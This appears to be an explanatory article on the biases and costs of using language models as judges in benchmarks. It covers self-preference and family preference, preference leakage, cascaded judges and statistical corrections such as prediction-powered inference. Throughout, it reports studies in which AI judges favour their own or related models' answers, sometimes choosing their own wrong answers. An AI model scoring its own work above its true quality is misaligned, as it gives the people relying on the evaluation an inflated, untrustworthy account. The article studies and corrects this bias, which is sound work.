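Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards answers from other models by the judge's maker. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, looked for cases where a judge scored its own text above other text that people considered equally good. They found that models better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. In its October 2026 guidance, Google warned that judges may give related models higher scores, as Lagonsin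 (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

### Why a high score for itself proves nothing

A judge that writes the best answers should give itself the highest scores, so the raw gap between its scores for its own answers and for others' reflects both quality and bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, illustrate this with a simulated judge that scores an answer at 0.8 times the answer's quality and adds 0.25 if the judge wrote it. The table applies that rule to three cases.

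| Quality of its own answers | Quality of others' answers | Score for itself | Score for others | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The bias is 0.25 in every row, but the raw gap is close to zero when the judge writes poor answers and nearly twice the bias when it writes good ones.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two with a regression on human scores:

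judge's score = α + δ + βS + γ·[own answer] + λ·[relative's answer] + η + error.

S is the human score for the same answer, and β measures how closely the judge follows it. δ is the judge's general leniency, η adjusts for the criterion (such as completeness or conciseness), and α is a constant. Each bracket is 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-preference and λ is the family preference.

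One study fitted a statistical model to nine language models' answers to 596 prompts, each scored by three trained annotators. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families.

The method depends on S being accurate, but the annotators agreed poorly, with an average Krippendorff's α of 0.28. Noise in S makes the regression underestimate β, so it accounts for only part of any real difference in quality. If a judge's answers are 0.10 better and the regression accounts for half of that, the other 0.05 is added to γ. This error would make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak models look biased against themselves, which is roughly what the study found, although GPT-3.5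 Turbo is an exception.

### Comparison with human votes

Arena (2026), the company that runs the Chatbot Arena website, compared the votes of LLM judges and people on the same pairs of answers. It reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. The increase is relative, so if people choose a model's answer 30% of the time, the model would choose it 51% of the time.

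Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from 2026 that people had voted on. According to the summary in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, most of the judges favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same maker, and the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

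The last figure makes the first harder to interpret. Some of the disagreement must be noise in single votes, but the judges may also share preferences that voters don't. If all twelve judges prefer carefully structured answers more strongly than voters do, a judge that writes such answers will seem to favour itself, even though the other eleven would favour its answers just as much.

Comparing how several judges score the same maker's systems can expose this, and the preregistered study did so for its five judges and nine systems. Each figure in the table is the judge's average score for a maker's systems minus the voters' average score for the same systems, where a win counts 1 and a tie 0.5. The last row compares each judge's figure for its own maker with its average for the other makers.

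| Maker of the systems | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.101 | +0.072 | −0.104 | +0.245 | −0.110 |
| Google | +0.081 | +0.091 | +0.126 | −0.114 | +0.155 |
| OpenAI | −0.019 | +0.002 | +0.099 | −0.074 | +0.125 |
| Mistral | −0.159 | −0.154 | −0.066 | −0.125 | −0.105 |
| Alibaba | −0.190 | −0.169 | −0.032 | −0.145 | −0.062 |
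| Judge's own maker minus the others | +0.173 | +0.129 | −0.136 | −0.039 | +0.193 |

According to the last row, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour their own makers, while Haiku disfavours its maker, Anthropic. Luna shows no clear preference for or against its maker, OpenAI, but it favours Anthropic more strongly than any other judge favours any maker.

The other rows suggest that most of Flash-Lite's apparent bias towards Google's systems may have nothing to do with who made it, because Haiku favours them almost as much. Voters placed the systems from Google and OpenAI in the first four places and the three from Anthropic in the last three. A judge that agrees with the voters but is more consistent will give the top systems more wins and the bottom ones fewer. Haiku and Flash-Lite, whose rankings were closest to the voters', both did this. Haiku's apparent bias against Claude could therefore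 be largely an exaggeration of the voters' own preferences.

Favouritism is harder to rule out for Opus and Sonnet. Exaggerating the voters' preferences would have lowered the Claude systems' scores, but both judges raised them, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. However, Luna, which is not an Anthropic model, raised the Claude systems' scores more than twice as much as Opus did.

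### Gold judgments and equally good answers

Most benchmarks have no votes to compare with. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "gold judgments", the majority vote of three models that are neither the judge nor its competitors. A judge shows self-preference if its ratings of its own answers are higher than the gold judgments.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses outside models to find answers of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10. This cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, with the two shown in both orders.

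LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave it equal pairs of answers by other models and designated one answer in each pair. It chose the designated answer both times in 43.4% of these pairs. Its self-preference is the difference between the two rates, 0.307.

| Result | Models | Most extreme |
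|---|---|---|
| Favoured themselves | 8 | LongCat-Flash-Chat, +0.307; DeepSeek V3.2, +0.226 |
| No significant preference | 3 | Grok 4 Fast, +0.035 |
| Disfavoured themselves | 9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, −0.229; Hunyuan A13B, −0.152 |

By this measure, nearly half of the models undervalued their own answers. Several models that could reliably tell very good answers from poor ones still strongly favoured their own.

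"Equal quality" is only approximate here. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, more than twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allowed between "equal" answers.

The baseline probably doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although they also expect it to. Each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its tastes. A judge that likes and writes long answers will still show self-preference, even if it would treat anyone else's long answer the same way. The results show which judges give their own answers an edge that GPT-5 and Gemini wouldn't give them, but not why.

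The paper's breakdown by task type is too inconsistent to rely on. For one Qwen model, it reports a self-preference of at least 0.47 on each of the three main types in a table and at least 0.33 in the text, but only 0.124 overall.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Answers to maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks can be checked without asking another judge to rate their quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models on tasks from MATH500 (maths), MMLU (knowledge) and MBPP+ (coding).

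Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges. They chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. On MATH500 questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models tended to choose their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did, at least on maths and factual questions.

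The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. For example, if Qwen's answer were right on 96 of 100 questions on which only one answer is right, and it voted for itself on all 96 and on 86% of the other four, about 96.6% of its votes for itself would be correct.

But that reassuring figure depends on weak opposition, since the seven competitors included models as small as Llama 3.2 1B. Against an equally accurate model, Qwen would be right on 50 of the 100 questions. If it favoured itself at the same rates, it would choose its own answer 93 times, and 43 of those choices would be wrong. This case matters most for a ranking because a leaderboard's closest contests are between equally good models.

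### Mistaken votes for itself and for others

A judge that got a question wrong probably can't recognize the right answer and might vote for any model's wrong answer, so a vote for its own may not be self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's and measured the probability that the judge voted for itself. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, measured the probability that the judge voted for that, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

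The table shows six of their results. The third column is the second minus the fourth.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
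| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. The summarization results from the 2024 self-recognition study fared worst, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their own.

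The 10.4% is an average over many small models and understates the problem for large ones. Qwen2.5 72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured self-preference on all three checkable tasks. On the open-ended questions of AlpacaEval, the baseline reversed the trend with size. The probability that a Qwen2.5 model voted for its own inferior answer fell from 50% for the smallest model to 22% for the 32B model, but once the baseline was applied, self-preference rose with size from about zero to 12 points.

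Some of these estimates come from very few cases, since strong models make few mistakes. The figure for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 comes from 20 questions. The small sample may also partly explain why the rerun found a 54% chance that the model would vote for itself, while Chen, Wei and colleagues had found 86%.

One objection to the test is that two wrong answers can contain different mistakes, and a judge that repeats its own mistake when checking answers will favour its own wrong answer over a different one. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and got similar though noisier results.

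A bigger problem with using the baseline to show that a judge is unbiased is that a judge can treat all wrong answers alike and still give itself an unfair lead. Suppose a judge and a rival each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The judge marks perfectly on the 80 questions it can solve and passes half of all answers, right or wrong, on the 20 it can't.

| Answers | Judge's own: passed | Rival's: passed |
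|---|---|---|
| Right, on questions the judge can solve | 80 of 80 | 64 of 64 |
| Wrong, on questions the judge can solve | – | 0 of 16 |
| Right, on questions the judge can't solve | – | 8 of 16 |
| Wrong, on questions the judge can't solve | 10 of 20 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 90 | 74 |

The baseline would show no self-preference here, because the judge passes half of the wrong answers to difficult questions whoever wrote them. Yet the judge scores itself 16 points above an equally good system, because all of its own mistakes are on questions where it can't spot them, and it can spot mistakes on the questions where the other system makes most of its own. The baseline is the right test of whether a judge favours text because the judge wrote it. But a benchmark maker needs to know whether the judge's own system gets more credit than it deserves, and the earlier measures are still relevant to that.

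### How a modest preference reorders close systems

The next example has five systems with the true pass rates shown. The same company made the judge and systems D and E. The judge marks correctly, except that it passes an extra 5% of all answers from D and E.

| System | True pass rate | Pass rate under the judge | Rank under the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 56% | 1 |
| B | 54% | 54% | 3 |
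| C | 52% | 52% | 5 |
| D | 50% | 55% | 2 |
| E | 48% | 53% | 4 |

The judge's item-level agreement with a perfect reference is 98%, but three of the ten pairs are now in the wrong order, and Kendall's τ is 0.4. A preference of 7 points instead of 5 would put D in first place. If the true pass rates had been 10 points apart, neither preference would have changed the order.

### Preference leakage

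A judge and a system can be related without having the same maker, because developers often train a model on answers that another company's model wrote. The student picks up some of the teacher's wording, layout and ways of reasoning. A judge that favours those features in its own answers, or in those of related models, will favour them in the student's too. Researchers call this bias preference leakage. Feng (2025), in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, defines self-preference broadly enough to include it, as a bias towards a judge's own outputs "or those similar".

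The connection between a judge and the model it scores can be easy to miss, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Meta made the underlying Llama model, and DeepSeek trained it further on output from DeepSeek's R1 model. A benchmark that barred Meta's judges from scoring Llama models would still let R1 score the distilled model.

To test for leakage, a benchmark maker could score a student before and after this training, using both the teacher and an unrelated judge. Suppose the student's win rate rises from 40% to 52% under the teacher and from 40% to 47% under the unrelated judge. The extra 5 points may come from leakage, or from real improvements that the teacher detects and the other judge doesn't. To find out which, people would have to label some of the answers on which the two judges differ.

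Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges only slightly favoured stories written by models from their own family.

### Remedies

The simplest precaution is not to use a judge to evaluate its own maker's systems. In the preregistered study, this would have removed between 31% and 63% of each judge's comparisons, because three companies made most of the systems. A benchmark can still cover those comparisons by assigning each pair of systems a judge from a company that made neither. This works less well for absolute scores, because judges differ in strictness and a system's score would depend on which judge it was assigned.

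Excluding judges that share a maker with a system being compared also fails to remove a judge's preferences among other makers' systems. That rule would have let GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI, decide comparisons between Anthropic's systems and Google's. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems by 0.245 and marked Google's down by 0.114, so it would have been among the worst choices.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues prompt the judge to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins most of the five wins the comparison. The idea is that a familiar style may sway an overall impression more easily than five specific choices. They report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the models with the strongest biases. A reduction of that size would lower LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference from 0.307 to about 0.21,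 still enough to reorder closely ranked systems. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original prompt asked for separate scores or a direct choice, so part of the improvement may come from changing the format.

The evidence is mixed on whether letting a judge reason first reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length improved most. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline, the benefit became inconsistent. Self-preference rose with reasoning in Qwen models, and on MMLU generally. Reasoning may mainly make a judge better at spotting wrong answers, whoever wrote them. That would still be worthwhile, since the judge would overlook fewer of its own mistakes.

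Another approach adjusts each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges, on the assumption that individual preferences will cancel out. It needs no human labels, and it reduces a preference that only one judge has, but it can't remove one that the judges share. In the preregistered study's table, the five judges' average preference for Anthropic's systems is +0.04, so moving Claude Opus 5.5 to the average would remove more than half of its +0.10. But all five judges scored the systems from Mistral and Alibaba, the two makers with no judge on the panel, lower than the voters did, by an average of 0.12 for each maker. Moving Claude Haiku 4.5 to the average would take its scores for Alibaba's system from 0.03 below the voters' to 0.12 below.

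## What a judge costs, and how to choose one

Judging in both orders, repeating verdicts and adding judges from other companies all increase the number of judgments that a benchmark has to pay for. The total is

cost = items × systems (or pairs) × answer orders × repeats × cost per judgment,

where the cost per judgment is the input tokens times their price plus the output tokens times theirs. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers set prices per million tokens. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. They include reasoning tokens, the working that some models write before they answer.

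Suppose a benchmark compares ten systems on 500 questions. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes 500 × 45 × 2 = 45,000 judgments. Each prompt has 2,000 tokens, and the judge writes 150 tokens of explanation and verdict. The judge is Claude Opus 4.6, whose list price in April 2026 was $5 per million input tokens. Suppose also that output tokens cost five times as much.

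| | Tokens per judgment | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2,000 | 90 million | $450 |
| Explanation and verdict | 150 | 6.75 million | $169 |
| Reasoning, if turned on | 2,000 | 90 million | $2,250 |

Judging costs $619 without reasoning and $2,869 with it. Comparing each system with a fixed baseline would take only 10,000 judgments and cost $638 with reasoning, but it would compare the ten systems with one another only indirectly.

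The 60,000 judgments in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study of Arena votes, cost about $157, or 0.26 cents each, averaged over cheap and expensive judges. The study kept reasoning off or low and used the providers' batch interfaces, which often offer discounts. Annotators in the MT-Bench study earned a dollar per question, and at that rate one human verdict on each of the 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $5,000.

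Judging AI agents costs more because the judge has to read long transcripts. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, the AI safety organization Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions. With reasoning set to high, one rating cost about $0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.42 with Claude Opus 4.8, roughly 15 and 160 times the average in the Arena study.

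### Price and accuracy

A higher price doesn't reliably buy a better judge. The table shows the list price and κ value that Norman and colleagues recorded for six of their 21 judges.

| Judge | Price per million input tokens | κ on preferences (MT-Bench) | κ on correctness (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 | 0.441 | 0.687 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.56 | 0.486 | 0.545 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | 0.461 | 0.720 |
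| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 0.489 | 0.875 |

DeepSeek V3.2 matches people's preferences about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at a ninth of the input price, but it is much worse at recognizing correct answers. On correctness, only GPT-oss 120B, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 offer good value, because each of the other 17 judges has a lower κ than some judge that costs the same or less. Opus may not be better than Gemini, since its κ is only 0.034 higher, which is within sampling error for JudgeBench's 350 items.

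A less accurate judge can be a cheaper way to rank systems. On JudgeBench, DeepSeek was right 79.1% of the time and Opus 95.6%. If their mistakes were pure noise, DeepSeek would need about 2.5 times as many comparisons as Opus to separate two close systems, by the earlier formula for judge noise. At a ninth of the price, it would still cost less. But this holds only if the mistakes are noise, and having every system answer the extra questions adds to the cost.

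Norman and colleagues left out the price of output because their judges wrote short verdicts with reasoning turned off or limited. Reasoning can make the cheaper judge the more expensive one. With the prompt from the worked example, and output again priced at five times input, a DeepSeek judgment with about 4,400 reasoning tokens would cost as much as an Opus judgment without reasoning.

### When a stronger judge or more reasoning helps

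On some hard tasks, a stronger judge adds little. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on 3,808 tasks in which an AI agent calls software tools and one call may need the result of another. It measures how closely the judges match a program that scores each attempt against a verified solution. When the judges couldn't see the solution, all six scored between 77% and 82% on the hardest tasks, although they ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to frontier models.

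Showing the judges the solution made their accuracy fall more slowly as tasks got harder. But it lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with the program by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, perhaps because they penalized valid attempts that differed from the solution. According to *AgentJudgeBench*, asking judges to reason step by step had a negligible effect, while a structured rubric added as much as 6.5 points for some combinations of judge and agent. With the solution available, QwQ-32B agreed most with the program, but GPT-oss 120B agreed most with human judgments.

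Apollo Research found that extended reasoning mainly helps small models, raising their rank correlation with the reference scores by 0.06 to 0.09. Without reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini had correlations of 0.67, 0.69 and 0.72, so even the largest gain would leave them well below Claude Sonnet 5, which reached 0.89 without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 0.012. GPT-5.5's correlation didn't clearly improve, and its average error fell by 0.05 on the ten-point scale, for an extra $0.10 per rating.

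Apollo suggests that the frontier models gained little from reasoning because its prompt already required a detailed written justification. Reasoning might therefore matter more for a judge that only outputs a letter. The reference scores came from language models that were told which failure Apollo had inserted in each session. Apollo's staff agreed with the scores in 99 of the 100 cases they checked, but judges could still score higher by sharing the reference models' biases.

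Across the judges, explanation length had almost no correlation with either measure of quality, so asking for longer explanations may only increase the cost.

### Tuning a cheap judge

A better prompt can be a cheaper improvement than a better model. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched 4,480 judge configurations, which combined seven open-weight models, 80 prompts, four temperatures and the choice of judging each pair in one order or both. They tested all of them on 400 human-labelled comparisons, the most promising 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 of those on 3,548. At each stage they selected for both accuracy and low cost.

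The search cost about $2,000. Salinas and colleagues estimate that it would have cost about $2 million to test the same judges by the methods of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, which have each judge rank a whole set of systems. Only a small part of the saving came from dropping weak configurations early, which reduced the number of verdicts from 15.9 million to about 4.7 million.

Much of the rest probably comes from using item-level agreement, which can distinguish two judges with far fewer verdicts than rank correlation can. With 6,500 verdicts each, Qwen2.5 32B and 72B agreed with people 48% and 50% of the time, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Their rank correlations were 0.90 and 0.88, but the standard errors of 0.05 and 0.07 were too large to distinguish the two judges.

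The format of the verdict mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Scoring both answers from 0 to 10 worked best, and averaging the results from both answer orders also helped. A worked example in the prompt improved the judgments of large models but worsened those of small ones. Asking the judge to explain its choice or answer the question itself first made results worse. But on MT-Bench's maths questions, GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes when it solved the problem first, so a prompt that works for one task may not suit another.

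On Arena-Hard, the tuned medium-sized judge's ranking of 20 systems had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, at $0.48 per 1,000 verdicts. GPT-4's ranking reached 0.90, at about $50 per 1,000. The difference in correlation is within sampling error, but the medium-sized judge costs about a hundredth as much. The tuned large judge agreed with people slightly more often than the medium-sized one, but its rank correlation was lower, at 0.86, a difference that could also be noise.

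### Passing uncertain items to a stronger judge

A benchmark can also reserve an expensive judge for difficult items. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge and passes an item to a stronger one only if the first judge's confidence is too low. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the item gets no verdict.

Language models tend to overstate their confidence in such judgments, so Jung and colleagues estimate that confidence by simulating annotators. They prompt the same judge up to five times, each time with a different set of labelled examples, and average the probabilities it gives each answer. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

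The researchers then set a confidence threshold using about 500 human labels. They start with a threshold near 1 and lower it gradually. At each step they measure how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human labels and calculate an upper confidence limit for that rate. They stop before the limit exceeds the rate they will tolerate. With their settings, this gives at least a 90% chance that agreement on the accepted items meets the target.

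The table gives results on Chatbot Arena comparisons. The cost is relative to having GPT-4 judge everything once.

| Target agreement | Judges, from first to last | Items judged | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (77.8% achieved) | GPT-4 only | 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 78% | 0.22 |
| 80% | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 | 68% | 0.13 |
| 85% | Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 61% | 0.66 |
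| 85%, five simulated annotators | Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 63% | 2.85 |

The savings depend on the target and the number of simulated annotators. With five annotators, the method cost almost three times as much as a single pass with GPT-4, for only two more points of coverage.

The method reaches higher agreement partly by skipping hard items. When Jung and colleagues collected extra labels, an average of 90% of people chose the majority answer on items the method judged, and 82% on items it skipped. At the 80% target, the method would leave about 2,240 of a benchmark's 10,000 comparisons without a verdict. Having people judge those at $1 per comparison would probably cost far more than all the automatic verdicts.

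Leaving out the skipped items is cheaper, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) warn in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can introduce a new bias if skipping is related to how well a system performs. The guarantee covers the accepted items as a whole, so agreement could be well above the target for one system and below it for another.

### A reward model trained on votes

With enough human votes, a benchmark's operators can train their own judge. Arena does this in AutoEval, which scores each answer with a reward model trained on millions of votes. To rate a new system, AutoEval takes real prompts from the website, each with two answers, and replaces one of the answers with the new system's answer to the same prompt. It uses the reward model's scores to calculate the probability that each answer would win. Arena combines these results with human votes on the other systems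 to produce a provisional ranking in under an hour.

Arena reports that its text model predicts human votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models used as judges. To test AutoEval on new systems, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate systems released later. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes.

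A correlation that high can come mostly from easy comparisons, so the head-to-head results are more informative. Across more than 40 systems, AutoEval picked the better of two systems more than 90% of the time when their ratings differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. On Arena's rating scale, a 10-point lead corresponds to winning only about 51.4% of comparisons. At gaps below 5 points, the human votes didn't separate the systems either.

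AutoEval's reward model still needs recent votes to stay accurate because, as Arena notes, users' expectations change and differences between the best systems become subtler. Arena labels the early scores provisional and updates them once enough people have voted. Because the model learns what voters prefer, it may also learn to reward persuasive wrong answers if voters do.

### Correcting a pass rate

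Human labels can also correct a judge's score. The earlier formula predicts the pass rate y that a judge will report from the true rate x and the shares of good and bad answers it passes (TPR and FPR). Solving it for x gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's answers. It passes 96% of good answers and 50% of bad ones (its false positive rate). The true pass rate is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.96 − 0.50), or about 65%.

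In practice the error rates are estimates too. Suppose the judge has marked 10,000 answers, and people label a separate random sample of 200, passing 130 and failing 70. The judge passes 125 of the 130 good answers and 35 of the 70 bad ones, so it passes 80% of the sample. Its false positive rate is estimated from only 70 answers, and the correction magnifies any error in it.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled sample to the judge's average on the other answers:

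estimate = judge's average + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict).

In the sample, people passed 5 answers that the judge failed and failed 35 that the judge passed. The average difference is (5 − 35) / 200 = −0.15, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 65%.

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels, and is about 0.64 here.

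| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 10,000 answers | 80% | 0.4 points |
| People only, 200 answers | 65% | 3.4 points |
| Correction for the two estimated error rates | 65% | 5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 65% | 3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 65% | 2.8 points |

The judge's own score looks the most precise but is 15 points too high. The error-rate correction removes this bias but is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not directly use the share of the sample that people passed, 65%. If the error rates were known exactly, the standard error would fall to 0.9 points. A large earlier study could supply more precise rates, but they may not hold for a new system.

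In this example, the best version of prediction-powered inference gives an estimate as precise as one from about 285 human labels without a judge. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size, and here it is 42% larger than the number of human labels used. Boyeau and colleagues found similar gains, of up to 50%, on Chatbot Arena data with GPT-4 as the judge.

Whether the gain is worth the money depends mostly on the price of a human label. At the Arena study's average price, 10,000 verdicts would cost about $26. The 85 extra labels they replace would cost $85 at $1 each, or over $4,000 if each took an expert an hour at $50.

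### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that such methods can't save much when the system is at least as good at its task as the judge is at marking it. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the effective sample size can grow by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts on that system's answers. They show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true pass rate. The factor is then at most 2, however many verdicts the judge produces. The limit applies to every unbiased method that combines a random sample of human labels with the judge's verdicts.

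Suppose a system passes 90% of its tasks and a judge agrees with people on 90% of its answers. In every 100 answers, there are 10 real failures and the judge makes 10 mistakes. If the judge passes everything, its 10 mistakes are the 10 failures, and it provides no information. At best, it catches all 10 failures and wrongly fails 10 good answers, in which case ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. High agreement doesn't help much here because the failures are as rare as the judge's mistakes.

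In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below 2. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum is 4. A detailed rubric or a reference solution might give the judge this advantage, and would then be worth paying for.

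An uncorrected judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every system is right wherever the judge is right. The systems then differ only on questions where the key is wrong, so each extra correct answer lowers a system's score, and the ranking is exactly reversed. Real systems don't fit this pattern exactly, but the ranking of ten leading models on MMLU still changed considerably when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of them correct, as the key.

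Because a judge's bias can differ between systems, the correction requires labels for each system. At 200 labels per system, ten systems would require 2,000 labels. Even then, if each system's score had the standard error of 2.8 points from the example and the errors were independent, the difference between two systems would have a standard error of about 4 points, too large to resolve a 2-point lead.

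### Using bounds on the error rates

It may be easier to put limits on a judge's error rates than to measure them exactly. If the judge in the example passes between 94% and 98% of good answers and between 40% and 60% of bad ones, an observed pass rate of 80% implies a true rate between 53% and 74%. We could tell from these limits that the system fails a 75% pass mark, but not whether it meets a 60% one.

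*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such bounds with human labels. Its method finds the system failure rate and the two judge error rates that make all the observed verdicts most probable, considering only error rates within the bounds. This prevents a small labelled sample from leading to implausible error rates.

The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but in the experiments Shen and colleagues calculated them from the labelled sample. They used ranges that should contain each error rate with 75% probability. These ranges narrow as labels accumulate.

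On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group raised the best reduction to about 30%. These maximum reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 43% more labels.

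The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Fixed bounds that exclude the true error rates introduce a bias that more data won't remove, so leaving the rates unrestricted is safer with a large labelled sample. When failures are rare, the bound on how often the judge flags acceptable answers matters most.

### Choosing a judge

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks before using a judge: report κ beside percent agreement, judge in both orders, repeat the judgments at least three times, and test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. These checks can rule out a poor judge, but they don't show how it will treat the systems in a new benchmark. A fuller procedure would be:

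1. State the conclusion that the benchmark should support. A ranking needs a judge that makes similar errors on every system, while a pass mark also needs one that is as strict as people are. Where a program can check the result, use the program.

2. Have people label a random sample of the benchmark's own answers from every system, with at least two people labelling some of the same items to show how far they agree. A small sample is enough to reject a bad judge. In the preregistered study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with voters about 70% of the time when it picked a winner, and GPT-6 Luna about 54%. A sample of 100 such comparisons would give a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. But separating Flash-Lite from Claude Haiku 4.5, at 69%, could take more than 16,000.

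3. Shortlist several judges from different companies, preferably ones with no system in the benchmark. Include cheap models, since two of them matched voters best in that study. Run each judge on a few dozen items and use the actual token counts, including reasoning, to estimate the full cost. Check that the output limit leaves room for the verdict. The Arena researchers' first limit, 300 tokens, cut off some responses, and they had to repeat a trial run.

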